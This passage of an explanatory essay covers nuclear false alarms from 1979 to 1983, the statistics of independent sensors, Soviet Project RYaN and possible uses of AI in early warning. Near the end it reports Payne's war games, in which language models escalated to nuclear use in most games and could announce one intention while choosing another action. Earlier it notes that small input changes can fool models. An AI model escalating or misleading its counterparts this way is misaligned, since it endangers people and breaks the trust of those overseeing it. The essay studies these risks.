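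Accounts also differ on whether the nuclear forces went on alert. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that the military had activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and had not raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown's memo is probably the better source, since it was secret and he wrote it within two weeks of the false alarm.

When the false alarm occurred, NORAD was testing software on the same computers that ran the live warnings, though newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for one. After the alarm, a separate test facility was built for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor.

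The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply was insulting. He noted that such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### The failed chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to three other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages apparently failed and replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. A message could then show "002" or "200" missiles instead of "000".

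Podvig reconstructed what followed in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), using declassified accounts that do not entirely agree. These are the main events in the early hours of 3 June, in Washington time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles, and eighteen seconds later 200 |
| 2.27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
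| 2.28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2.31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2.37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2.39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference, the lowest level |
| 2.40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2.49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
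| 2.51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2.54 | NORAD formally answers that there is no attack |
| 2.58 | SAC ends its alert |

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports on an investigation for the Senate. Air Force staff told the investigators that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and each command post was seeing different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed.

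In November, only the first of these reasons was as clear, because the test scenario was designed to resemble an attack. The chip produced nonsense, which was much easier to recognise as a false alarm.

It is less clear why the alarm lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer called the higher conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous. He thinks the officers could have stopped much earlier but kept following their checklists, which did not cover what to do when nobody trusted the machine.

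On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and it recurred. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. NORAD formally rejected the warning after three and a half minutes, but SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display. The GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day, probably by mistake. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, puts the response below that level, and Hart and Goldwater list no such conference.

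The chip is the likely cause, and engineers who analysed the equipment blamed it, but some doubt remains. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests. Podvig also points out that stray 2s do not explain the six missiles that appeared on one screen on 6 June, or the 9,000 that had appeared elsewhere on 28 May.

The design of the system made the fault worse, whatever the chip did. NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending, so its officers could report that their own screens were clear but could not explain why SAC's showed many missiles. NORAD then added one and stopped testing the lines with blank attack warnings. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the crews at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first.

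One well-known story may belong to either alarm. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive placed the calls in November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The hour and the changing missile counts fit June, but Gates also mentions exercise tapes, which fit November. He heard the story from Brzezinski and may have mixed up the two events.

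### How close were these alarms to war?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly assessed the false data at every step. Crews can also shut down a bomber's engines after starting them, and senior officials would have had to make many more decisions before any aircraft left to attack. The GAO, however, wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis.

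Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, argues that the same faults could have been far more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night or if there had been a serious confrontation. The officers might then have launched the bombers or worse. Journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own screens and react to it. An unnamed defence official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

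Both views are reasonable, because the human checks worked but conditions were favourable. The officers had a second source of information, no other reason to expect an attack, and, in June, an obviously absurd display. Hart and Goldwater themselves wondered whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

### Stanislav Petrov and the alarm of 26 September 1983

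On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and a panel lit up, reading "LAUNCH". The computer had detected an American missile and rated the detection highly reliable. It then reported several more, apparently five in all, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) retells this from the journalist David Hoffman's history of the period.

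Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, but the alarm showed only a handful. Neither radar nor the telescope that watched for launches had confirmed an attack. The lack of radar confirmation probably meant little so soon after the alarm, because the Soviet Union had no radars near the launch sites and its radars could detect missiles only late in their flight. The small number of missiles was much better evidence against an attack. Petrov telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm.

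Petrov told Hoffman in an interview that he decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He knew that the system had flaws, and he said he "had a funny feeling" in his gut. The five-minute figure rests on his memory alone, unlike the American timings.

The popular account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war by himself, overstates his role. He could not have ordered or stopped a launch, and the computer had already sent the alert to the General Staff. According to Podvig, officers would next have had to validate the alarm and set up a call that probably included the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If those on the call agreed, they would have sent a preliminary command, without which the system could not physically transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then have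 waited for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leadership decided whether to retaliate.

"Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," Podvig told Korducki. When Petrov received an award at the UN in 2006, Russia's mission there said that no one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a response required confirmation from several systems.

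Three weeks before Petrov's false alarm, Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet intelligence was also looking for signs of a surprise attack, under a programme called RYaN. Bright Star Sound's *Skepticism*, a web page that defends the stronger claim for Petrov, quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who thought the whole Soviet system had come to expect an attack and was ready to "retaliate very quickly".

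Blair's argument is a good reason not to assume that frightened leaders would have followed their procedure. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone. But the leaders would have had to skip the most important step in the procedure in response to a warning of only five missiles, and Podvig thinks they might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear explosion. A preliminary command was a more realistic danger. The threshold for sending one was not especially high, and the command would have brought Soviet forces a step closer to launch at a very tense time.

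The record therefore supports the more modest claim that Petrov contradicted a computer his superiors were proud of, and was right. Podvig calls this courageous. Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

The procedure that makes Podvig confident about 1983 does not protect every country. An American president may launch before any warhead lands. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has also mentioned the possibility of using nuclear weapons in response to reliable data about a missile launch, although Podvig suspects this is partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

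### Why a good warning system is usually wrong

Petrov also had a good statistical reason to be suspicious. When an event is extremely rare, even an excellent detector produces more false alarms than true ones. The numbers below illustrate this but do not describe any real system.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, which means about one attack in 2,700 years. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The probability that an alarm is real follows from Bayes' theorem:

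P(attack given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

Over 100 million days, there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1 per cent, would be real.

A state could add a second sensor of the same quality and respond only if both give an alarm on the same day. If their errors are independent, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. They would jointly detect 98 of the 100 attacks. With 98 real alarms and one false one, about 99 per cent of joint alarms would be real. Requiring both alarms would also mean missing one more attack in a hundred.

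This is the statistical case for dual phenomenology. It depends almost entirely on the word "independent". If some of the false alarms affect both sensors at once, the benefit quickly disappears:

| Share of false alarms that hit both sensors | Real joint alarms | False joint alarms | Chance that a joint alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 11 | 90% |
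| 1% | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| 10% | 98 | 1,001 | 9% |

In the last row, nine out of ten false alarms still affect only one sensor and do no harm. But the remaining tenth amounts to a thousand false joint alarms, ten times the number of attacks.

The real American system gave warnings more often than the one in the illustration. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. Four events in those eighteen months, none of them an attack, led to threat assessment conferences: a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit, the test data, a Soviet training launch and the chip. Four false warnings in 547 days is one every 137 days. At that rate, with the same one-in-a-million chance of attack, only about one warning in 7,400 would be real. However, officials held these conferences to check a warning before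 deciding whether to believe it, and nobody had ever convened the higher conference that includes the president.

An attack is more likely in a crisis, so the figure of one in a million is then too low. If the daily chance rises to one in a thousand, an alarm from a single sensor is right about 91 per cent of the time, and officers should take it more seriously than they would at other times. But the chips fail no less often in a crisis, and a false alarm looks just as convincing as a real one. A president who acted on an alarm from a single sensor would still have about a one-in-eleven chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

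The details of an alarm can also change the odds that it is real. Petrov's system reported five missiles, a plausible number for a fault but a strange one for a surprise attack. The more a false alarm resembles the attack people expect, the less its details help them recognize the error.

### How one AI model could make two sensors fail together

Engineers could train a single model to detect attacks from the infrared and radar data together. The satellites and radars would remain physically independent, but their errors might no longer be independent, for at least three reasons.

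Since there are no recordings of a real mass attack, engineers would have to train the model partly on simulated attacks. If the simulations are wrong about what an attack looks like, the model may misread both the plume data and the radar data at the same time. Because a radar track always accompanies a bright plume in the training examples, the model may also learn to expect one after every plume. A reflection that looks like a plume could then lead it to treat ordinary radar noise as a missile. A faulty update, or test data that leaks into the live system, would affect everything the model reports.

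In each case an officer might see "satellite: confirmed, radar: confirmed" on her screen and believe she had two independent sources when she had only one. The phantom missile that Patriot batteries reported in Iraq may have been a similar case. The November 1979 test scenario also imitated several kinds of missile detection at once, but it failed to convince people because they could look at the satellite and radar data without going through NORAD's computer.

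Merging the data can sometimes help. If the satellite indicates an attack but the radar doesn't show the many tracks it should, a model that uses both sensors could flag the satellite warning as probably false. Merging becomes dangerous when the combined assessment replaces the separate feeds, or when the officers no longer know how to read them.

### AI in warning systems today

Automatic classification of missile launches is much older than modern AI. Hart and Goldwater explain that in 1980 American satellites already triggered the warning process by comparing the heat they detected with the heat of previously observed Soviet missiles. The Soviet system also relied on a computer for the first judgement.

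Much less is publicly known about software that learns from data, and Saltini and colleagues disagree with Shanahan about whether it is already entering nuclear command systems. Amoroso and colleagues observe that nuclear states have not ruled out using AI to identify launches, detect launch preparations or suggest a response. They discuss launch identification as a proposal and do not describe a system in service.

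The evidence points to strong interest and a great deal of conventional automation, but it does not establish that any country now uses a machine-learning model to determine which signals count as a missile launch. Governments would have good reason to keep such a model secret, so the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring.

Podvig suspects that the design of the warning network and the assumptions behind it matter more than whether part of the software is AI. Officers have always based their decisions on information processed by computers, and in 1980 they gave weight to a row of random numbers even though sensor data contradicted them.

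### What AI could improve

Supporters expect AI to detect launches sooner and make fewer mistakes, and so give leaders more time to decide. The claim about fewer mistakes is the most persuasive for the everyday work of a warning centre. In the first half of 1980, American command posts held 2,228 missile display conferences, or about twelve a day, and only 69 of them concerned a possible threat to North America. Natural heat sources that resembled a missile caused many of the rest. A model could learn from thousands of such events, and officers with fewer harmless signals to assess should have more attention for a serious one.

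Better classification might also have helped in 1983, when the satellite system itself reported launches that had not taken place. It would not have prevented the two American false alarms, because in November 1979 the computers displayed a simulated attack written for a test, and in June 1980 the fault was in equipment used after the analysis.

Software that continuously compared the outgoing messages with the sensor data would have found the contradiction in seconds. After June 1980, NORAD added programs that checked that each message matched its input. This did not require AI, but a modern model might find a wider range of inconsistencies. The model would flag warnings as unreliable, so an error by the model would be less likely to start a war, though it could delay the response to a real attack.

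### Would it give leaders more time?

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster detection would give leaders more time, though they agree that a few extra minutes would be very valuable. Tests can establish only a model's average accuracy, not whether it is right on a given occasion. Even a very accurate model may produce one false detection in many years, and that one could lead to an unjustified nuclear strike. People would therefore have to check the model's detections, which could take at least as much time as the model had saved.

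If a model cut the first assessment from two minutes to ten seconds, but officers then spent three minutes working out whether to believe it, they would take 70 seconds longer than if they had received the old assessment and accepted it at once.

Officers would not have accepted the old assessment at once either. They checked the warnings in 1979 and 1980 too, so only the additional checking time should be subtracted from the time AI saves. If the old warning needed two minutes of checking and the new one needs three, the model still saves 50 seconds. It could save more if it displayed the relevant satellite images and radar tracks beside its conclusion, or if one team checked the warning while another reached the president's advisers. Amoroso and colleagues offer no measurements of any of this. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that faster detection would give the president more time,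 but it does not prove that it never could.

Software also cannot shorten the roughly ten minutes before missiles come into view of the ground radars. If a model's confidence is high enough after one minute that people stop waiting for the radar, they gain about nine minutes by giving up the second sensor, their most valuable check.

The events of 3 June 1980 suggest that delays in resolving a false alarm do not always come from analysis. Three minutes after the first false display, NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, but another half-hour passed before everyone had stood down. A faster computer would have shortened that half-hour only if the officers had also had permission to act on its output.

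Leaders might not use the saved minutes to think. According to Israeli officers, commanders in Gaza used faster software to demand more targets. A nuclear command could similarly use faster warning to prepare its forces sooner, leaving its leaders with the same few minutes to decide and missiles closer to launch.

Amoroso and colleagues add a legal reason for checking a warning before responding. A state may use force in self-defence only if this is necessary and proportionate, and international lawyers disagree about how this rule applies to a state that honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack. Most of that debate has been about cyberattacks. The question would be far more serious after a nuclear strike, and a court ruling would come too late to help the victims.

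### Missing data, deception and opacity

A model built to recognise missile attacks has no real attacks to learn from, though supporters can reply that it would have plenty of real launches. In March 1980, for example, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the unusual path of one triggered a threat assessment conference. A missile's plume presumably looks much the same in a test as in a war, so a model could learn to recognise a launch quite well.

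It would be hard for an AI system to learn what distinguishes an attack from a test, or how the data would look once warheads began to destroy the radars. People have the same problem. Petrov assumed that an attack would involve hundreds of missiles, but he could explain that assumption to his superiors, and they could disagree with it.

The scarcity of data also makes it hard to prove that a system is safe. To be 95 per cent sure that it gives a false alarm no more than once in 10,000 days, testers would have to watch it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. They could run a model on decades of stored sensor data in much less time. That would test how the model classifies old signals, but not how it classifies signals from a new kind of missile, or whether the chips, cables and operators around it are reliable.

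Deception is another worry. Researchers have found that a model can completely misclassify an input after small changes that a person would ignore or see through. Amoroso and colleagues argue that nobody can currently rule out such errors in nuclear warning. An enemy might use them to hide an attack, and a third party might want to simulate one.

Such tricks are probably harder against a satellite than against a digital photograph, because the attacker would have to alter something physical, such as a rocket's exhaust, without practising on the secret model. An attacker who broke into the network could insert false data instead, but that would also deceive a system without AI. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater feared that an enemy might feed in false data to confuse the command posts before a real attack.

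Podvig notes that this fear can itself distort the judgement of the people who are supposed to catch mistakes. An officer who knows that an enemy may tamper with the system can no longer take an empty radar screen as proof that there is no attack, because somebody might have blinded the radar.

The last problem is that often no one can say why a model reached its conclusion. In 1980 SAC could telephone NORAD and ask what its sensors had detected. Podvig imagines the same call when a sophisticated AI has generated what is on the screen and the officers at NORAD do not understand how either. According to Amoroso and colleagues, trying to explain the model's conclusion would take still more time.

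Opacity is partly an old problem. In 1980, NORAD's officers did not know what their own equipment was sending, but SAC did not need to understand the faulty chip to see that the satellites and radars contradicted the warning. Officers could check an opaque model in the same way if they had direct access to the sensor data, enough skill to read it, and the authority to reject the model's conclusion, and if they resisted automation bias.

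But even people who know that a machine is wrong may do what their procedures require. By 6 June 1980 the Air Force knew that its warning system was reporting missiles that did not exist, and NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, but SAC's crews still ran to their bombers. Podvig attributes this to SAC's procedures, which were built on the assumption that a Soviet attack could come at any minute. A more accurate model would not have changed that assumption.

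## Soviet Project RYaN and AI in nuclear intelligence

Early-warning sensors can detect an attack only once a missile is in the air, but intelligence officers start work days or months earlier. They locate the other side's missiles and submarines, estimate what its leaders intend, and tell their own leaders what to expect. Those expectations affect how people interpret an alarm. Petrov doubted a warning of five missiles because he had learned to expect hundreds. If he had heard for weeks that the Americans planned to begin with only a few, he might well have believed the warning.

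In 1983 Soviet leaders had a particular reason to want forecasts of an attack, because NATO was about to station American Pershing II missiles in West Germany. By Soviet calculations, the missiles would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. The KGB, the Soviet security service, estimated that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack, so a spy who learned of the decision could give Moscow about a week's notice.

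Both figures come from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The government declassified most of it in 2015. According to the Board, the eight-minute figure was based on an error about the Pershing II's range. Warsaw Pact sources put the range at 2,500 kilometres, but the missile could fly only 1,800, not far enough to reach Moscow from its planned bases.

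### What the KGB told its officers to look for

RYaN takes its name from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In the spring of 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence made finding signs of an attack their top priority, and the KGB pressed its East European allies to help.

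Some of the requests were obvious, such as those for information on NATO's war plans and any political decision to start a war. Officers also had to watch President Reagan's airborne command post, the arrangements for succession if he died, and the vice president's crisis staff. They even had to track the movement of money and gold on Wall Street, and of fine jewellery and rare paintings, presumably because rich people who knew war was coming would move their valuables.

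An indicator like this is useful only if it is much more common before an attack than at other times, but museums also move paintings for exhibitions. The KGB eventually recognised part of the problem. In August 1984 one of its generals, Shapkin, visited East Berlin to discuss RYaN with the Stasi, the East German security service. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) summarises the talks. Shapkin warned against being misled by the many Western measures that looked like preparations for an attack. He added that about a third of NATO's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real decision to attack might produce few of the expected signs. He wanted to limit the list of indicators to steps an attacker could not avoid.

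### A score out of 100

RYaN also involved a computer model. According to the Advisory Board, the KGB developed it in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It contained 40,000 weighted items on military, political and economic strength, reportedly chosen because Soviet experts thought such factors had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, received the results monthly.

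The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

The score measured relative strength, not American intentions. The KGB linked the two by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. Data about coal or tanks could not test that assumption. The United States did not attack, even though Soviet power kept declining until the state collapsed in 1991.

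The single number also did not show how much it depended on the weights. An error of about 11 per cent could have turned a score of 45 into 40. Yet the Board suspected that the format appealed to the Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

It is unclear how much influence the model had. The Board repeats a claim, whose source is redacted, that the Soviet Union would have attacked first within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plans based on the score, and the model was apparently not connected to military operations. People chose the weights, read the results and would have decided how to respond. A commitment to keep humans in charge of the launch would not have corrected any errors in the score.

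### Why officers sent alarming reports they did not believe

In February 1983 the KGB told its offices in NATO countries to report on RYaN every two weeks, even if they had learned nothing new. A rule like this can be useful, because headquarters then knows that an officer has looked and found nothing. But the KGB had also told its officers that NATO was preparing for war, so an empty report could look like laziness or doubt about official policy.

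None of the political officers in London who worked on RYaN believed that an attack was near, and two told their chief that Moscow was wrong. Nevertheless, the London office sent alarming reports about Western military preparations because headquarters had asked for evidence of them. Headquarters could then take these reports as a reason to ask for more, and some of the officers suspected that the reports were partly responsible for Moscow's fear.

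By August 1984 the KGB had changed its rule, at least on paper. Selected officers abroad were to report monthly and receive general instructions instead of the full list of indicators. According to Wolf's note, the reasons were to maintain secrecy and avoid boilerplate language. Officers who do not know exactly which phrases headquarters is looking for will find it harder to repeat them back.

### RYaN and the war scare of 1983

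From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The exercise used new procedures and simulated a rise from normal readiness to a general alert. According to the National Security Archive, some features, such as consultations with cells in Washington and London, matched the KGB's indicators for an attack.

Soviet forces reacted much more strongly than in earlier years. The Advisory Board reported more than 36 intelligence flights, helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and aircraft on 30-minute readiness. It concluded that the Soviet leaders' fear was real, and that the Americans might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which published the review after a 12-year fight for its release, took it as proof that the war scare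 was genuine.

The evidence for a Soviet war scare is disputed. In early 1984 John McMahon, the acting director of the CIA, wrote in a memo posted by the National Security Archive that Soviet leaders had used international tension to mobilise their people before. They also wanted to stop the Pershing deployment, which gave them a reason to exaggerate their fear. Some historians have called the study of the war scare "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis". The archive came to think that Soviet leaders were afraid but also exaggerated their fear.

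That is probably right about the leaders, but it does not show that RYaN brought them close to war. The KGB did not create the division meant to monitor the indicators around the clock until July 1984, eight months after Able Archer. It gave the division 50 of the 300 posts set aside for RYaN, and Shapkin admitted that its structure was still tentative. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, which introduces a collection of translated files, likewise describes the warning system as a joint effort still in development. The 200 people the Board mentions may have worked only on the computer model, or the Board's sources may have exaggerated how complete it was.

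The KGB did not send its urgent telegram asking its West European offices for signs of an attack until 8 or 9 November, so replies to it cannot have caused Soviet air units to stop normal flying on 4 November. Two years of earlier reports may still have made commanders more likely to see an exercise as a threat, but there is no good evidence that Moscow ever received a RYaN report that an attack was under way.

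### Finding a missile before it moves

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring AI for finding patterns in intelligence, as Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence*. They could use it to look for the other side's retaliatory force, the weapons meant to survive a first strike and hit back. Silos stay in one place, so states also put missiles on lorries and submarines. Software could compare satellite images of a forest road, pick out a launcher under netting and direct another satellite to it. At sea, it could search hours of underwater recordings for the faint sound of a submarine among the noise of merchant ships and whales.

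The sooner a mobile launcher is found in a satellite image, the smaller the area an attacker has to target. For example, suppose the launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour and an attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If analysts need an hour to find the launcher in the image, it could be 60 kilometres away when the missile lands, anywhere in a circle of about 11,300 square kilometres. If software finds it in one minute, the circle shrinks to about 1,340 square kilometres, roughly an eighth of the size. That is still a large area to destroy, but new images taken during the missile's flight would narrow it further if the attacker could change the missile's aim.

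To prevent retaliation, an attacker must find and destroy all of the launchers. Suppose a state has 50 launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, about five survive on average, and the attacker has only a 0.5 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99 per cent per launcher, that chance rises to about 60 per cent. A sensible attacker would be unlikely to start a nuclear war with either chance of success. But the defender does not know the attacker's real chance per launcher, and may react long before it reaches 99 per cent.

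The Soviet navy did something similar without AI, responding to vulnerability by getting its weapons ready to fire sooner. Only about 15 to 18 per cent of its missile submarines were normally at sea or on their way to their patrol areas, and Moscow knew from a spy ring in the US Navy that the Americans were good at tracking them. According to the Advisory Board, submarines on duty before 1980 had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. They could launch within three hours by October 1980, and within 20 minutes at some point between 1982 and 1985. The navy also had other reasons for this change, including a general fear of surprise attack.

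Better AI tracking could have the same effect even if the software has no role in launch orders. A government that thinks its launchers are visible may disperse them in a crisis, let local commanders fire them, or plan to launch before enemy missiles land. If it disperses them, the other side would see on satellite images that launchers were leaving their bases, which could also be the first step of an attack. Each president could therefore keep sole control of the launch decision but have less time to make it.

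### When being watched is reassuring

Tracking can also calm a crisis. During Able Archer, Soviet reconnaissance flights were probably checking whether American naval forces were moving forward. A clear picture of ships in their usual positions is better evidence than a rumour from an officer in London who has to report something. If software can check hundreds of bases every day, leaders may learn sooner that a frightening report about one of them means nothing.

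The same methods can help verify arms control agreements, which have long relied on satellites to count launchers. Counting is much less dangerous than targeting, which requires an attacker to know the position of every launcher at the same moment. Inspectors checking that a state has no more than 50 launchers can use week-old pictures, as long as they avoid counting the same launcher twice. Two governments could therefore agree to exchange totals or delayed images without revealing where their launchers are now.

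The weakness is that the same satellites and software could do both jobs. A state that promises to use only old pictures cannot easily prove it has not looked at the new ones. Verification is probably most reassuring for states that also keep enough submarines hidden at sea, because they need not fear losing their whole force when someone counts their lorries.

### From many reports to one assessment

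A second use of AI is to combine intelligence reports into an assessment for leaders. A language model could read intercepted messages, satellite analysis, agents' reports and foreign newspapers, then write two pages on whether another state is preparing for war. This could save analysts days of reading and might reveal a connection that no single office would see. In the early 1980s, for example, the FBI noticed that Czechoslovak spies were suddenly looking much harder for signs of war, but this information, which good software might have flagged, never reached the analysts who were writing about Soviet fears.

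The software would also have to recognise when several reports repeat the same information. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an attack is coming. She then receives ten reports, each twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not. If the reports are independent, they double the odds ten times, raising the chance of an attack to about 51 per cent. If the officers who wrote them all copied the same newspaper article, the ten reports should count as one, and the chance rises to only 0.2 per cent.

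A fluent summary could hide the difference, because "Ten sources report unusual activity" would be true in both cases. The London reports had a related problem, since officers in different cities were all answering the same request from Moscow. To judge the summary, a leader's advisers would need to see where each claim came from and what the collectors had been asked to find.

Another danger is that the software reports only the most likely explanation. American analysts did this without AI in May and August 1984, when they told the president that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of war. The Advisory Board later criticised them for explaining away contrary evidence, and for treating Soviet statements about the danger as propaganda when they knew little about how the Kremlin made decisions.

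The Board wanted important assessments to set out each serious explanation and rate both how likely it was and how much harm would follow if leaders wrongly rejected it. For example, an analyst in 1984 might have thought the Soviet alarm was 80 per cent likely to be propaganda and 20 per cent likely to be real fear. The less likely explanation could still deserve more of leaders' attention, because mistaking propaganda for fear might lead them to soften an exercise for no reason, while mistaking fear for propaganda might lead them to hold an exercise that provoked an attack.

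Software could follow this format and keep listing the unlikely explanation when a tired analyst would drop it. But the ratings would carry the same risk as the KGB's score. A leader who sees "20 per cent" may assume somebody measured it, when in fact a model estimated it from unchecked reports.

### Payne's nuclear war games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave as leaders in a nuclear crisis. Rivera and colleagues had found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simpler conflict scenarios. Payne ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, with three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once.

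Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numerical values assigned to them.

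On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, an "accident" also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of pushing the action one to three steps higher. The opponent saw the result but did not learn that it was an accident.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, which would be 20 of the 21. This may slightly overstate actual use, because his category includes everything from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and some of the higher options are only threats. Threats of all-out nuclear attack, or worse, occurred in 76 per cent of the games. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident raised GPT-5.2's lower choice to the maximum.

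None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to where they had started. Deadlines apparently made a large difference to GPT-5.2, which reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

### How much the rules explain

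The rules rewarded some of this aggression. A model that made a concession while its opponent advanced would lose territory. The rules counted nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out attack on the same turn, so a side could destroy the other's cities and still win. A real leader would have to expect retaliation from surviving submarines.

The instructions also pushed the models towards nuclear use. One scenario stated that failing to act first "means certain destruction". Another mentioned the nuclear taboo but added that "all options must be considered" when the nation faced annihilation.

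Payne replies that the wording did not determine the results, because the models behaved very differently under the same instructions. Those differences do need another explanation, but the wording could still have made all three models more aggressive than they would otherwise have been. Testing a version in which both sides lose after any large nuclear attack would help to separate the effect of the wording from the differences between models.

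Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about every finding. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other scenario details. He also expected newer models to replace the ones he tested soon, and they have. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing beyond escalation to include arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

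### A simulated leader is not an adviser

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The more realistic use is advice, and his games are weak evidence of how well models would do that. He asked the models to play ambitious leaders with reputations to protect. An intelligence agency would instead ask a model questions such as whether ten reports about a missile base come from independent sources. A model's willingness to use nuclear weapons in a game may not predict how well it answers such questions.

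The games also had no human between the model's output and the action. A president might reject reckless advice at once but might accept a mistaken summary that contains no recommendation, because it looks like neutral information. Payne did not test either possibility, and his games did not include forged documents or agents who exaggerate to please headquarters.

The predictions are more relevant, since forecasting an opponent's next move is close to what an intelligence analyst does. Claude's forecasts were close to the opponent's actual move about 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate aggression and Gemini to overestimate it. In one game, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that its opponent's false threats were hiding preparations for a real strike, but it predicted only another threat, and the opponent struck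 on that turn. However, all these opponents were language models, and a model that predicts them well may not predict a frightened politician well.

Researchers could better test AI advice by giving two groups of experienced officers the same file of intelligence reports. One group would also receive an AI summary with a planted error, such as counting copied reports as separate sources. Researchers could then measure how many officers found the error, how long they took, and whether their estimate of the likelihood of an attack changed.

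## What nuclear-armed states have promised about human control

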